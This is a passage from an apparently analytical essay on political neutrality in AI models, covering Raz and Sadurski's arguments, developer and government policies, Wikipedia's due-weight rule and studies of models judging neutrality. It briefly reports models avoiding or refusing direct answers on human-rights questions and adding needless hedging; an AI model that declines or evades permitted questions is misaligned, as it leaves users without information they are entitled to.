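Even when a model leaves the balance between camps unchanged, the smaller camp may object. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes a similar case that the philosopher Alan Montefiore described in 1975. Two children are quarrelling, and each asks their father for support. If he refuses to intervene, the older child will win because she is stronger and more resourceful. She will also win if he helps or hinders both equally. Remaining neutral therefore means letting the stronger child win, and Montefiore remarks that this may look like a very odd form of neutrality to the weaker one.

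Joseph Raz used the example of the father in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to separate neutrality from fairness. According to Raz, you are neutral between two parties only if you can affect their fortunes and you help or hinder them equally. Neutrality in the full sense, which he calls principled neutrality, also requires that you act as you do because the effect is equal. If the effect is equal by accident, you have only by-product neutrality. The father who stays out can be neutral in the full sense and still be unfair to the weaker child. Raz concludes that acting neutrally is sometimes unfair, and that in such cases there may be no reason to be neutral.

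A model that mirrors a population's views leaves each camp about as strong as before, so the larger camp wins.

A model that reproduces the 80/20 corpus produces new arguments for whoever asks, four for the ban to every one against. Its developer may also think of itself as staying out of the quarrel, but the father gives neither child anything, whereas the developer is closer to a father who helps each child in proportion to how loudly she already shouts. The model therefore fails Raz's test of neutrality as well as being unfair. If the corpus happened to contain equal amounts of text for each side, the model might pass, but only as a by-product, and the next corpus could favor either side.

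Impartiality, in the sense of equal treatment, is closer to what Raz calls fairness than to what he calls neutrality. If a father makes each child listen while the other explains, the older child loses the advantage of being louder. She could correctly complain that he has hindered her more than her brother. The legal philosopher Leslie Green, whom Iwasa also quotes, observed that the liberal philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin sometimes seem to mean little more by neutrality than impartiality or fairness. Iwasa prefers Raz's strict sense and dismisses theirs as rhetoric. For a language model, however, the looser sense is more useful, because a developer can control how the model treats two sides but can only estimate how much its answers will help or hinder each side.

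The analogy of the father suits disputes about values, where the amount of text mostly reflects who writes and how much, but it is a poor guide to disputes that measurements can settle. Being older and stronger has nothing to do with being right, whereas a position may fill more of a corpus because the evidence supports it. In that case, giving the other side equal weight would create false balance.

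Raz also notes that a state can be neutral only about people's chances of living by the ideals they already hold, or also about which ideals they come to adopt. He assumes that defenders of neutrality want both. His critic Wojciech Sadurski replied in 1990 that neutrality about which ideals people adopt is impossible and that liberals don't need it, but that neutrality about people's existing ideals is realistic.

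An assistant can more easily be neutral when it helps people with the views they already have. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI tells the assistant to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum on request. The assistant should write an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, and even one for why Stalin was a good leader, though the approved reply to that request mentions the millions of deaths. But people also ask assistants what to think, so a developer can't dismiss neutrality about which views people adopt as easily as Sadurski did. OpenAI tries to address this with the rule that the assistant should be objective by default.

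### Neutral compared with what

Raz's main argument against neutrality is that whether you have helped or hindered someone depends on the baseline you compare your conduct with. He thinks that several baselines are always available and that there is no reason to prefer one over the others.

His example is Uruguay during the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, when it had no commercial or other relations with either country. Suppose it could have supplied a commodity that was useful to both but scarce in only one. If we compare Uruguay's conduct with what it did before the war, sending nothing is neutral, and most people would say that starting to supply one side after the fighting began would break its neutrality. But sending nothing hinders the country with the shortage if we compare it with what Uruguay could have done. Helping and not helping can therefore each count as neutral or partisan,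 depending on the comparison.

The same problem arises in the town if 80% of the corpus supports the ban but only 60% of residents do. A developer who takes the corpus as the baseline will say that training the model to present both cases equally disadvantages the ban's supporters, while one who starts from residents' opinions will say that leaving the model alone favors them. If the baseline is equal space for each side, even a model that perfectly mirrors the town is partisan. The developer can't avoid choosing a baseline by leaving the model alone, because that accepts the corpus as the baseline.

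Sadurski answered that the right baseline is what the parties could reasonably expect. Somalia and Ethiopia went to war with rational expectations about their resources, including which foreign suppliers they could count on. Neither could count on Uruguay, so Uruguay hindered neither side by sending nothing. Iwasa replies that people in the same circumstances can form different rational expectations because they start from different assumptions.

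Sadurski's idea works better for assistants than for wars, because a developer can publish rules so that anyone who reads them knows what to expect, whichever side they are on. OpenAI, for example, lets its assistant change its default tone in response to hints in the conversation, but lets it depart from its default of objectivity only on an explicit instruction, because people should be able to rely on objectivity and notice when it changes.

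However, meeting expectations is not enough to make a model neutral. If a company announced that its model would favour car bans and the model then did so, anyone who had read the announcement would have expected it. The company would have been honest, but few people would call the model neutral. A published baseline still needs a justification that both sides could accept. Equal treatment has one, since each side can endorse it without knowing which side will have more supporters or more text.

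Raz and Sadurski also disagreed about how much neutrality has to cover. Raz distinguished narrow neutrality, which covers resources the parties want only because of the conflict, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything useful in the conflict. In a war, selling weapons to one side violates narrow neutrality, and continuing to sell food to one side violates comprehensive neutrality. Raz thought a state could not be narrowly neutral between ways of life, because pursuing a good life involves the whole of life, so nothing lies outside the conflict.

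Sadurski replied that ways of life need particular resources, and that a state can attend to those. Better sports facilities won't satisfy a man whom a militantly atheist state prevents from becoming a priest, but the state can still treat his wishes and other people's neutrally where the priesthood is concerned. Iwasa objects that letting him become a priest isn't neutral towards people who want to live in an atheist community, since they can't have one if he gets his way.

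An assistant faces a milder version of this problem. Its answers about asthma, bus fares and the decline of small shops all affect what residents think of the car ban, and no developer can balance all of those effects. Sadurski's narrower aim seems right here. The model can treat both sides alike when someone asks about the ban, and can answer a question about asthma without adjusting for how the answer might affect opinions of the ban.

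### More than two positions

Raz's cases have two parties, and Iwasa argues that neutrality becomes almost impossible with more. Suppose people want different amounts of some good, too much is as bad as too little, and the state has to supply the same amount to everyone. If A wants −4 and B wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 away from each. But if a third person, C, wants 1, that policy gives C exactly what C wants. No amount is equally far from all three, because at most two different points on a line can be the same distance from a third.

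Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by moving far from everybody, for instance by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. This holds only if the distances are compared by their ratios. At 1,000, the three people are 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what they want, so the distances are within about 1 per cent of each other. But the largest and smallest differ by 10, compared with 5 when the state supplies 1. If distance measures how badly people do, supplying 1,000 makes everyone much worse off without making them more equal.

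The argument is a good reason not to treat a middle position as neutral. If one resident thinks driving into the centre should be free, another thinks it should cost five pounds and a third thinks it should cost ten, a model that recommends five has sided with the second. But unlike Iwasa's state, a model doesn't have to choose a single amount. It can describe all three proposals without recommending any, and it can give equal space to any number of positions.

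Space in an answer is also scarce. If a model divides a 500-word answer equally between two positions, each gets about 250 words. Suppose someone then points out that the ban's opponents are really two groups, residents who need their cars and shopkeepers who fear losing customers. If the model counts three positions, each gets about 167 words, and the case against the ban grows from half of the answer to two thirds, even though nobody has changed their mind or found a new argument.

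Mirroring doesn't have this problem. If the 400 opponents consist of 250 residents and 150 shopkeepers, the model expresses the two views 25 and 15 per cent of the time, and opposition still adds up to 40 per cent. Equal coverage, however, needs a rule for counting positions. A sensible rule would count the answers to the question asked, here yes and no, and treat the two groups' concerns as arguments for the same answer. Equal treatment depends less on the count, because it concerns how the model handles each argument more than how many words the argument gets.

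### Full neutrality and its approximations

Fisher and colleagues accept most of this scepticism. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that full neutrality is impossible in theory and, at present, in practice. Besides the trouble with moderate views and biased training data, they point out that neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Following Iwasa, they add that inaction favours the stronger side. They also doubt that anyone could verify full neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

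Their remark about tolerance echoes the legal scholar Michael Perry's claim, which Iwasa relies on, that no justification of neutral politics can itself be neutral. A theocrat and a Stalinist both reject the idea that government should stand back from their dispute, so anyone who argues that it should takes a side against them. This seems correct, but it shows only that impartiality isn't neutral about its own value. Impartiality may still be possible between supporters and opponents of a car ban, who can both accept it. In discussing alternatives to their view, Fisher and colleagues similarly allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that these forms rest on values such as tolerance.

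Equal treatment is also easier to verify than neutrality of effect or intention. An outsider can ask a model to argue for the ban and then against it, and compare the results, without knowing what the developer intended or what readers will do.

Fisher and colleagues take from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a model may approximate neutrality even though it can't fully achieve it. They propose eight approximations and assess them by five criteria: utility, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user agency (people's control over what information they get).

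| Approximation | What happens | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels it as biased | Safety, fairness |
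| Uniform neutrality | The model gives the same answer whoever asks | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares the user's leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Safety, clarity |

Each of the eight approximations fails either safety or user agency. This is partly because of how Fisher and colleagues define the terms, since an approach that lets people get any view they like will let some of them get harmful ones. Three also fail on fairness, and these allow a model to be openly one-sided. Labels and documentation make a slant visible without removing it, so it seems odd to call them forms of neutrality.

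Uniform neutrality comes out best, failing only on user agency. In the notation of Fisher and colleagues, it requires

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L),

where x is a question, M is the model's response, and K and L are two sets of information about the person asking, such as their location. Somebody who asks where to register to vote should get an equally informative answer in a liberal state and a conservative one.

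Even a model that told everybody to support the car ban would satisfy this formula. So would a model that mirrored the town, as long as every resident had the same chance of getting each answer. Fisher and colleagues add a condition, missing from the formula, that the model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. This does compare the sides, but impartiality means applying the same standard to both, which need not produce equal results. If one president governed better by that standard, an impartial model could say more good things about him.

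Reflective neutrality instead means agreeing with each user's view. The name comes from therapists who stay neutral by repeating a patient's thoughts back to them. This approach gives people what they want and avoids imposing one company's slant on everyone, but it may reinforce their biases and reduce their contact with opposing views. Although it treats users alike, it doesn't treat positions alike within a conversation, which is what a person undecided about the car ban would need.

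### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI has chosen a version of uniform neutrality as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Model Spec lets the model adapt its style to what people seem to prefer, but its viewpoint only if they ask. This distinction matters more than it used to because the revision also explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand people's preferences, and a model with a long memory could often guess a user's politics.

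The older version illustrates the same rule with a user who asks whether the assistant prefers the current or the former president. OpenAI rejects a reply that picks the current president, and it also rejects "I like whichever president you like!", which is an example of reflective neutrality. In its own consumer products, OpenAI also commits not to let localisation override any rule above the weakest level, except to comply with the law. Objectivity is above that level, so ChatGPT should not adopt a country's majority opinions just because the user lives there.

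The revision also rules out mirroring the views of a future population. Altman told Carlson that he expected humanity's moral view to change, and a capable model might try to predict how. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model takes control away from people if it decides for itself which choices a later society should make.

OpenAI's revised document still relies partly on population shares, because it adds a default of following relevant social norms, which depend on what most people in a place accept. OpenAI thus seems to want a model to be impartial about opinions and closer to mirroring the population about manners. That combination makes sense and resembles the charitable reading of Altman's two answers. But when people disagree about the norm itself, as with which pronouns to use for a transgender person, following a norm means taking a side.

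People may also encounter answers that differ from the default. A developer who builds a product on an OpenAI model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a plain no. OpenAI admits that the user may not know about the instruction. The company has promised only that it will never intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT.

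Anthropic's stated aim is the closest to equal treatment. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, the company said it wanted Claude to be even-handed. It tested this with the swap used in the definition of impartiality, requesting the same task from a left-wing and a right-wing point of view and comparing the quality of the two replies. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks for reticence mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The number of people who hold a view still matters, because in the 2025 text Anthropic calls for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and consensus depends on how many people agree.

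Meta mixed the two meanings when it announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue, which is impartiality. It also wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed the training data available on the internet, so it did not treat the corpus as neutral. But a left lean has to be measured from some centre, and Meta didn't say whether this was the average voter, equal space for two parties or something else.

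The American executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It defines neutral models as nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the models unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued implementing guidance that directs agencies to write these principles into contracts and collect documentation from vendors.

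The order's definition depends more on intention and disclosure than on how a model treats two sides, though the order does not ask models to mirror public opinion. A developer that trained a model on a lopsided corpus and did nothing to correct it would not have intentionally encoded anything, even though the model's answers would heavily favor one side. Like Montefiore's father, the developer could say that it had stayed out. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion, a target of opponents on the right, as its only example of a dogma. A rule that held both sides to the same standard would have given no examples or one from each side.

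### Who decides what is contested

All of these texts apply to contested questions, so somebody has to decide which questions are contested. Critics of impartiality argue that this decision lets the developer's politics back in. A company can favour a view by declaring the matter settled, or protect a discredited view by declaring the matter open.

OpenAI tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. It gives easy examples, saying that tall people should be allowed to play sports and that it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. These examples don't help with a question such as whether a rich country may turn away refugees, where the dispute is partly about which positions are legitimate. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the revised document have overdetermined answers,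 so they fail to teach the model what to do in hard cases.

Reasonable judgments about which questions are contested can differ widely, even on human rights. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, turned them into questions, and decided in advance that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, presented several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o also classified the responses and a human check found 75 per cent agreement with its labels. Still, a gap this large suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated as open many questions that the researchers considered closed. The researchers call their choice of desired answers subjective.

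Fisher and colleagues consider two ways to make such decisions. A developer can write a fixed decision tree, which outsiders can inspect but which handles some questions badly. Their example is whether human activity causes climate change, a question with a well-supported answer that people still dispute along political lines. Alternatively, the developer can let users choose the responses they prefer and combine their choices, which is more flexible but lets the majority dominate. Fisher and colleagues take the idea of reasonable pluralism from Rawls, who left "reasonable" vague on purpose.

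Part of the objection applies to every kind of neutrality. A developer who mirrors a population must also decide whether to mirror its views on the shape of the Earth. And a developer can consider how many people hold a view when deciding whether it gets a hearing, without giving more popular views a longer one. A town council might require fifty signatures before it debates a proposal, then give each side the same time to speak however many people signed.

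An impartial developer can also apply the same standard to every claim when it decides what is contested. If it treats a left-wing factual claim as settled because several large studies agree, it should also treat a right-wing claim with equally good support as settled. Outsiders can look for pairs of claims that have similar support but were treated differently. This doesn't resolve disputes about values, where there may be no studies to compare, but it makes the most obvious kind of favouritism easier to catch.

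The objection is still partly right, because it matters more who decides which views to include when a model gives each included view equal space. Five of the town's residents want to ban bicycles as well as cars. If the developer counts their view as a third position in the debate, it gets about 167 words of a 500-word answer. If the developer decides that it isn't a serious position, it gets none. A mirroring model would express the view in about five answers out of a thousand, so leaving it out by mistake would change very little.

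## The case for weighting views by their place in reliable sources

Instead of mirroring a population's opinions or giving every position equal space, a model can give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reputable published sources and describe them all in the same impartial tone. Wikipedia's editors call a view's proportionate share of space its due weight. OpenAI has a similar rule that attention should follow "acceptance and evidential support."

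Due weight replaces p(v), the share of people who hold view v, with r(v), the view's share of the coverage in reliable sources. An article should give v a share of its space close to r(v), and usually none if r(v) is tiny. This is a kind of mirroring, but the population it mirrors is a set of texts that someone has selected. The writer also describes contested views without adopting any of them, as an impartial writer would.

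Suppose 20 reliable sources have discussed the town's car ban, and 15 of them favour it. A 500-word answer would give the supporters 375 words and the opponents 125. That is a wider gap than equal space or the residents' split would produce. The bicycle ban gets no space unless a reliable source has discussed it. If several planning journals have argued for it, it gets some space even if nobody in the town agrees.

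### How Wikipedia's policy changed

Larry Sanger launched Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001 and drafted early versions of its neutrality policy. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger quotes his last draft, from January 2002, in which he told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" and not to let an article "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct".

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) quotes the current wording of the neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, which requires editors to represent views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". The requirement covers only significant views that reliable sources have published. The sentence from 2002 doesn't mention proportion or sources.

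Under another change, editors should attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to whoever makes them but state uncontested facts outright. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, give "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" as an example of a fact wrongly presented as an opinion. Sanger would keep the attribution, and suggests writing that astronomers commonly regard the flat Earth theory as pseudoscience, so that the judgment is theirs and not Wikipedia's.

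Johnson and colleagues divide the policy into tone and due weight, and say that due weight is often much harder to assess. They describe the aim as summarizing impartially, which can still produce content that is not impartial. If the reliable sources on a subject are mostly hostile, a fair summary will be quite negative too.

### Why the public's views don't count

Under the policy, editors should disregard how common a view is among the general public, or among themselves, when they decide how much weight it deserves. The reasoning goes back to a September 2003 email from Wales to a Wikipedia mailing list. If most people in a field hold a view, he argued, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent adherents. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps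 in an article of its own, even if the editor can prove it is true.

Due weight therefore depends on a view's place in reliable sources, not on whether the view is true. Volunteers who may have no training in a subject can't referee proofs, and the policy doesn't require them to. The drawback is that Wikipedia will be late to accept the correct view whenever a lone dissenter turns out to be right.

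Defenders of the policy think this drawback is worth accepting to avoid false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparable when one has much stronger evidence. Suppose 300 of the town's 1,000 adults believe that exhaust fumes are harmless. A mirroring model would repeat this belief in three answers out of ten, and a model that gave equal space to both positions would spend half of every answer on it. A model that followed due weight would give it a sentence at most, because hardly any medical research supports it.

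A single sentence can create false balance. In the policy's example, the Nazi hunter Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving, a Holocaust denier, disputes his analysis. Each side gets one name and half a sentence, so a reader can't tell that nearly all historians agree with Wiesenthal.

Equal treatment can also avoid false balance, but someone has to apply the standard of evidence. Due weight lets a writer who can't judge the evidence rely on people who can.

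British broadcasters work under a similar rule, called due impartiality. Ofcom, the regulator, says that "due" means appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, and that broadcasters need not give every view equal time. In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, applied this rule to science. A programme could include a view that most scientists rejected, but it had to make clear how much credibility that view carried. A broadcaster's own editors decide what is due, though people can complain afterwards, whereas a Wikipedia editor has to point to published sources.

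### Sanger's objection

Sanger thinks choosing the sources settles the dispute before anyone starts writing. He argues that people with different worldviews disagree sharply about which sources are reliable, so declaring some unreliable in advance will "inevitably make the entire encyclopedia biased".

In the town, for example, suppose 40 newspapers, blogs and reports discuss the car ban, 20 on each side. If editors reject 5 of the supporters' sources and 15 of the opponents', they are left with the split of 15 to 5, and the opponents' share of the answer falls from a half to a quarter. If the rejected sources had invented their figures, the opponents have little reason to complain. But if the editors took opposition to the ban as a sign of bad judgment, the split reflects their own opinion while appearing to measure the balance of views in reliable sources.

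Sanger believes something like this has happened. He describes the range of views Wikipedia takes seriously as "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive". The Week's *Wikipedia* quotes his complaint that the editors' list of sources rates the left-leaning channel MSNBC as reliable, but the conservative Fox News and New York Post as generally unreliable. When Wikipedians answer that they follow the majority of mainstream sources, Sanger replies that the majority depends on the reference group. Anyone who wants to mirror a population's views has the same problem.

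One of Sanger's stronger examples concerns the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. He says that for the first few years editors either kept the laboratory-leak theory out of articles or called it a conspiracy theory. He also says that Wikipedia still described the theory as unsupported by evidence in June 2025, and that mainstream scientists now find it highly plausible. If he is right about the scientists, editors failed to apply their own policy, which required them to give the theory more space as scientific opinion shifted.

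He also objects to the statement that Donald Trump made many false and misleading statements, because Trump and many of his supporters would disagree. This objection is weaker, because if disagreement by the person concerned turned a fact into an opinion, an encyclopedia could not report that anybody had lied.

Sanger wants editors to accept a much wider variety of sources, including some blogs, and to attribute every disputed claim. He thinks competing views should generally get equal space, and even extreme minority positions should not disappear entirely. The result then depends on how editors count positions, since a camp that splits in two gains space. Sanger also complains that invoking false balance means picking winners "regardless of how views are found in the general population", but giving views equal space also ignores how common they are in that population. He allows editors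 to divide space by how many of the people affected, or how many academics, hold each view, though he calls this an imperfect solution for disputes with many sides.

He too accepts some filtering of views. He says that writing can be neutral only relative to some range of opinions, and that an encyclopedia can't cover every view because "there are many cranks in the world". An encyclopedia of American politics may take the right to own firearms for granted, but one of British politics may not. This concession weakens his claim that choosing sources in advance makes everything biased, because someone has to set any limit on the range. He disagrees with other Wikipedians about how wide the range should be and who should set it.

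### Wikipedians' replies

In Edit History's *Larry Sanger’s Nine Theses on Wikipedia, Ranked*, Wikipedia editor David Lovett found Wikipedia's present policy "not too far from what Sanger wishes" and suggests that Sanger's real complaint is about how editors apply it. He also thinks Sanger confuses three lists of sources. Only the list of spam websites stops an editor from adding a link. The other two record what editors think of particular outlets, and Lovett has cited Fox News where he thought it appropriate.

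Johnson and colleagues likewise say that editors judge reliability case by case. They distinguish it from bias, since a biased source can still get its facts right. A government's statement may give only the official line, but it is an excellent source for what that line is. According to osna.fm's *Wikipedia Founder Defends Encyclopedia Against Bias Accusations*, Wales has denied that the policies discriminate against conservative outlets, though he acknowledged a disparity in the American media landscape.

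These replies show that the filter is more flexible than Sanger suggests, but they don't show that it is fair. Wikipedia's editors discuss sources until they reach what they call consensus on which are reliable. In June 2026 a group of editors proposed a common neutrality standard for all of Wikipedia's language editions. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) explains that articles would have to summarise the points of view found in reliable sources, and that no consensus among editors could override this. An editor called ToBeFree objected that consensus often amounts to a vote, with different results in different editions. The objection seems right, because the rule would still depend on consensus if editors used consensus to choose the sources.

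A determined enough group can take over the whole process. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's editor-written newspaper, summarises research by Viktorija Car and Dijana Šobota on the Croatian edition, where right-wing administrators used the rules on neutrality and verifiability to suppress dissent and enforce one ideological position. So Sanger's worry about who controls the filter holds even if he is wrong that the left controls it on the English edition.

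Lovett had also pointed out that Sanger was free to fix the articles he disliked. The same issue of The Signpost reports that editors banned him from editing in June 2026, mainly for urging his 90,000 followers on X to support his proposed project on intellectual diversity.

### Views that sources hold and views that sources report

People can agree about which sources are reliable and still disagree about what it means to summarise them. Johnson and colleagues write that editors aim to reflect a controversy without resolving it. *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2025) criticised an earlier draft of their paper for implying that there is only one way to do this.

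Wales and other editors ran into the problem in November 2025, according to a draft Signpost article. Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide stated as fact that Israel was committing one. Wales, writing in a personal capacity, said this breached the neutrality policy because the claim was highly contested. An editor asked why Wikipedia should give the same weight to openly partisan governments and commentators as to UN bodies and human rights scholars, which the editor considered largely impartial. "Because that's what neutrality demands," Wales replied, since major governments were among those debating the issue. Another editor answered that the wording had emerged from dozens of hours of discussion.

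The phrase "published by reliable sources" can support both positions. It could mean the conclusions that reliable sources reach themselves, which would give the scholars' findings the most weight. It could also include any view that those sources report, such as government statements quoted in good newspapers. The more a writer relies on newspapers and the more broadly they read the phrase, the more the article will reflect the views of the people newspapers quote.

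The political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that American journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range of debate among officials. He found that critical opinion in The New York Times's coverage of American funding for Nicaragua's Contra rebels in the 1980s followed the level of opposition in Congress. If he is right, a dissenting view can lose its due weight because politicians have stopped defending it, even though nobody has answered its arguments.

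### Language models as judges of neutrality

Wales told Fortune (2026) that Wikipedia does not let AI write articles because the error rate is still too high. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate question, whether a model can recognise a breach of the neutrality policy when given the rules. It used sentences that Wikipedia editors had changed for bias between 2004 and 2019, along with the editors' rewrites.

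Researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium to classify 300 sentences, half originals and half rewrites, as neutral or biased. They tested each model with no definition of neutrality, with five rules from Wikipedia's policy, and with a narrower set of rules about language. The five rules are to avoid stating opinions as facts, avoid stating contested claims as facts, avoid stating facts as opinions, avoid judgmental wording, and indicate the relative prominence of opposing views. The models were right 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the definition made no significant difference. The best result, after the researchers optimised the instructions, was 64 per cent.

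The models also erred in different directions. ChatGPT 3.5 classified about 71 per cent of the sentences as biased, and Mistral-Medium about 43 per cent. Strong words caused errors even when a sentence attributed them to somebody else. GPT-4 flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, although under the policy editors should attribute such opinions carefully.

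GPT-4 did better at rewriting 200 biased sentences. It removed 79 per cent of the words that editors had removed, but only 37 per cent of its removals matched theirs. When 147 American crowdworkers compared its rewrites with the editors' without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70 per cent of the time. They also found its versions more fluent, which may have influenced their choice. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites and found that the most common needless additions were hedges and "unnecessary both-sideism". An instruction to be neutral can therefore push a model towards false balance, and readers may not object to the result.

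Current models are far more capable than these three, the newest of which dates from early 2024, so the accuracy figures are little evidence of how well current models would do. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested only half of the policy, the part on biased language, because a model can judge that from the sentence alone, whereas judging due weight requires knowledge of the sources.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used newer models to judge whole articles. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, with articles written by its language model, Grok. The researchers collected 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments between 2016 and 2023, and had four models rate each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased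 in favour.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia, though they differed enormously in how often they did so. The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. On Grokipedia, articles were 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation that a politician's party was further to the economic right. On Wikipedia, economic ideology made no detectable difference, but articles were 0.08 points more favourable for each standard deviation increase in the party's support for LGBT equality. This gives some support to Sanger's charge of a progressive slant, though the effect is small.

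The judges' definition of neutrality followed Wikipedia's in most respects. A neutral text should present significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", avoid taking sides, separate facts from opinions and keep an even tone. But the definition didn't mention reliable sources, so the judges weren't told what the space given to each viewpoint should be proportional to, and they saw only the article. An article that dwells on a minister's corruption may be biased, or it may give due weight to sources that do the same.

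When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 per cent of the ratings did not change. They reasonably take this as a sign that the definition hadn't favoured Wikipedia. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that definitions made little difference, and in both studies the models seem to have relied mostly on what they had already learned about neutral writing. Nobody has checked the encyclopedia ratings against human judgments. The ratings are decent evidence that Grokipedia's tone is more slanted, but weak evidence about whether either encyclopedia gives views their due weight.

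### Facts and values

Due weight works best on factual questions, because reliability can be measured there. If a research group correctly predicted how much pollution would fall after car bans in other towns, its prediction for the next town deserves some weight. Editors can judge a source by its record on matters unrelated to the dispute, a test both camps could accept before they know which sources will pass. This partly answers Sanger. English Wikipedia also applies stricter standards to sources on medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and better evidence is available.

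Even on factual questions, prominence is only a rough substitute for evidence. Ten newspapers that carry the same agency report provide one piece of evidence, and one well-designed study can outweigh nine poor ones.

Other parts of the dispute are about values. Nobody can measure whether cleaner air is worth a harder journey to the doctor for people who can't walk far. A newspaper that never gets a fact wrong has no special authority on this, and neither does an expert on air pollution. If a model gives their opinions extra weight anyway, it mirrors the values of people who publish in reputable places, and urban planners publish much more than patients do.

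A defender of due weight could reply that published arguments are usually better than unpublished ones, because editors and critics have tested them. That is a good reason to take arguments from reliable sources, but a weaker reason to give each view space in proportion to how many authors hold it, because those numbers depend partly on who becomes an author.

Wikipedia's policy handles value judgments mainly by having editors attribute them to the people who made them. Editors should not write that genocide is evil, but they may report that a named person has called it the epitome of human evil. Attribution lets editors report a view without endorsing it, but it doesn't determine how much space each view should get.

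One solution is to use due weight for the factual parts of an answer and equal treatment for the rest. A model asked about the car ban could say that most studies predict a fall in pollution, mention the doubters briefly, and then present both sides equally on whether the benefit justifies the inconvenience. This is harder when one word combines a factual claim with a judgment. Whether a state has committed genocide depends on what its forces did and what its leaders intended, but the word also condemns them. Editors who all accepted Wikipedia's policy could not agree whether to use it in the article's first sentence.

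## Whether majority opinion is a principled default

Wikipedia's editors disregard how common a view is among the public. An assistant can do the same when it is free to describe a dispute without taking a side, but a user may want a one-word answer, or a program built on the model may need a yes or a no. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) forced six models to pick a side on 220 contested questions, from public policy to software engineering, and treated each pick as the model's own position. A model that then argues for that position whatever the user asked leaves control with its developer, while one that adopts the user's view leaves control with the user. Giving the majority's answer would seem to leave control with neither, which may be part of why Altman was attracted to a "weighted average".

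### Majority and modal opinion

A majority view is one that more than half of a population holds. The modal view is the most common one, and most people may reject it. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults has a disused market hall, which 350 of them want to demolish, 330 want to turn into a library and 320 want to turn into a cinema. Demolition is the modal view, with 35 per cent, but the other 65 per cent reject it. If a resident asks what should happen to the hall, a model that gives the modal view will tell her to demolish it, even though most of the adults would say no if asked whether to demolish it.

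*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In it, 52 per cent of a group would rather eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent at an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are then listed as separate options, its supporters split 26/26 and the Indian restaurant wins, although nobody's preference between the restaurants has changed.

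Online opinion doesn't come with a list of options, so whoever sorts the posts has to make one. Suppose most posts about the market hall favor keeping it but disagree about how to use it. An accurate count will show a majority for keeping the hall if the posts are sorted into "keep" and "demolish", but it may show demolition as the most common view if they are sorted by proposed use.

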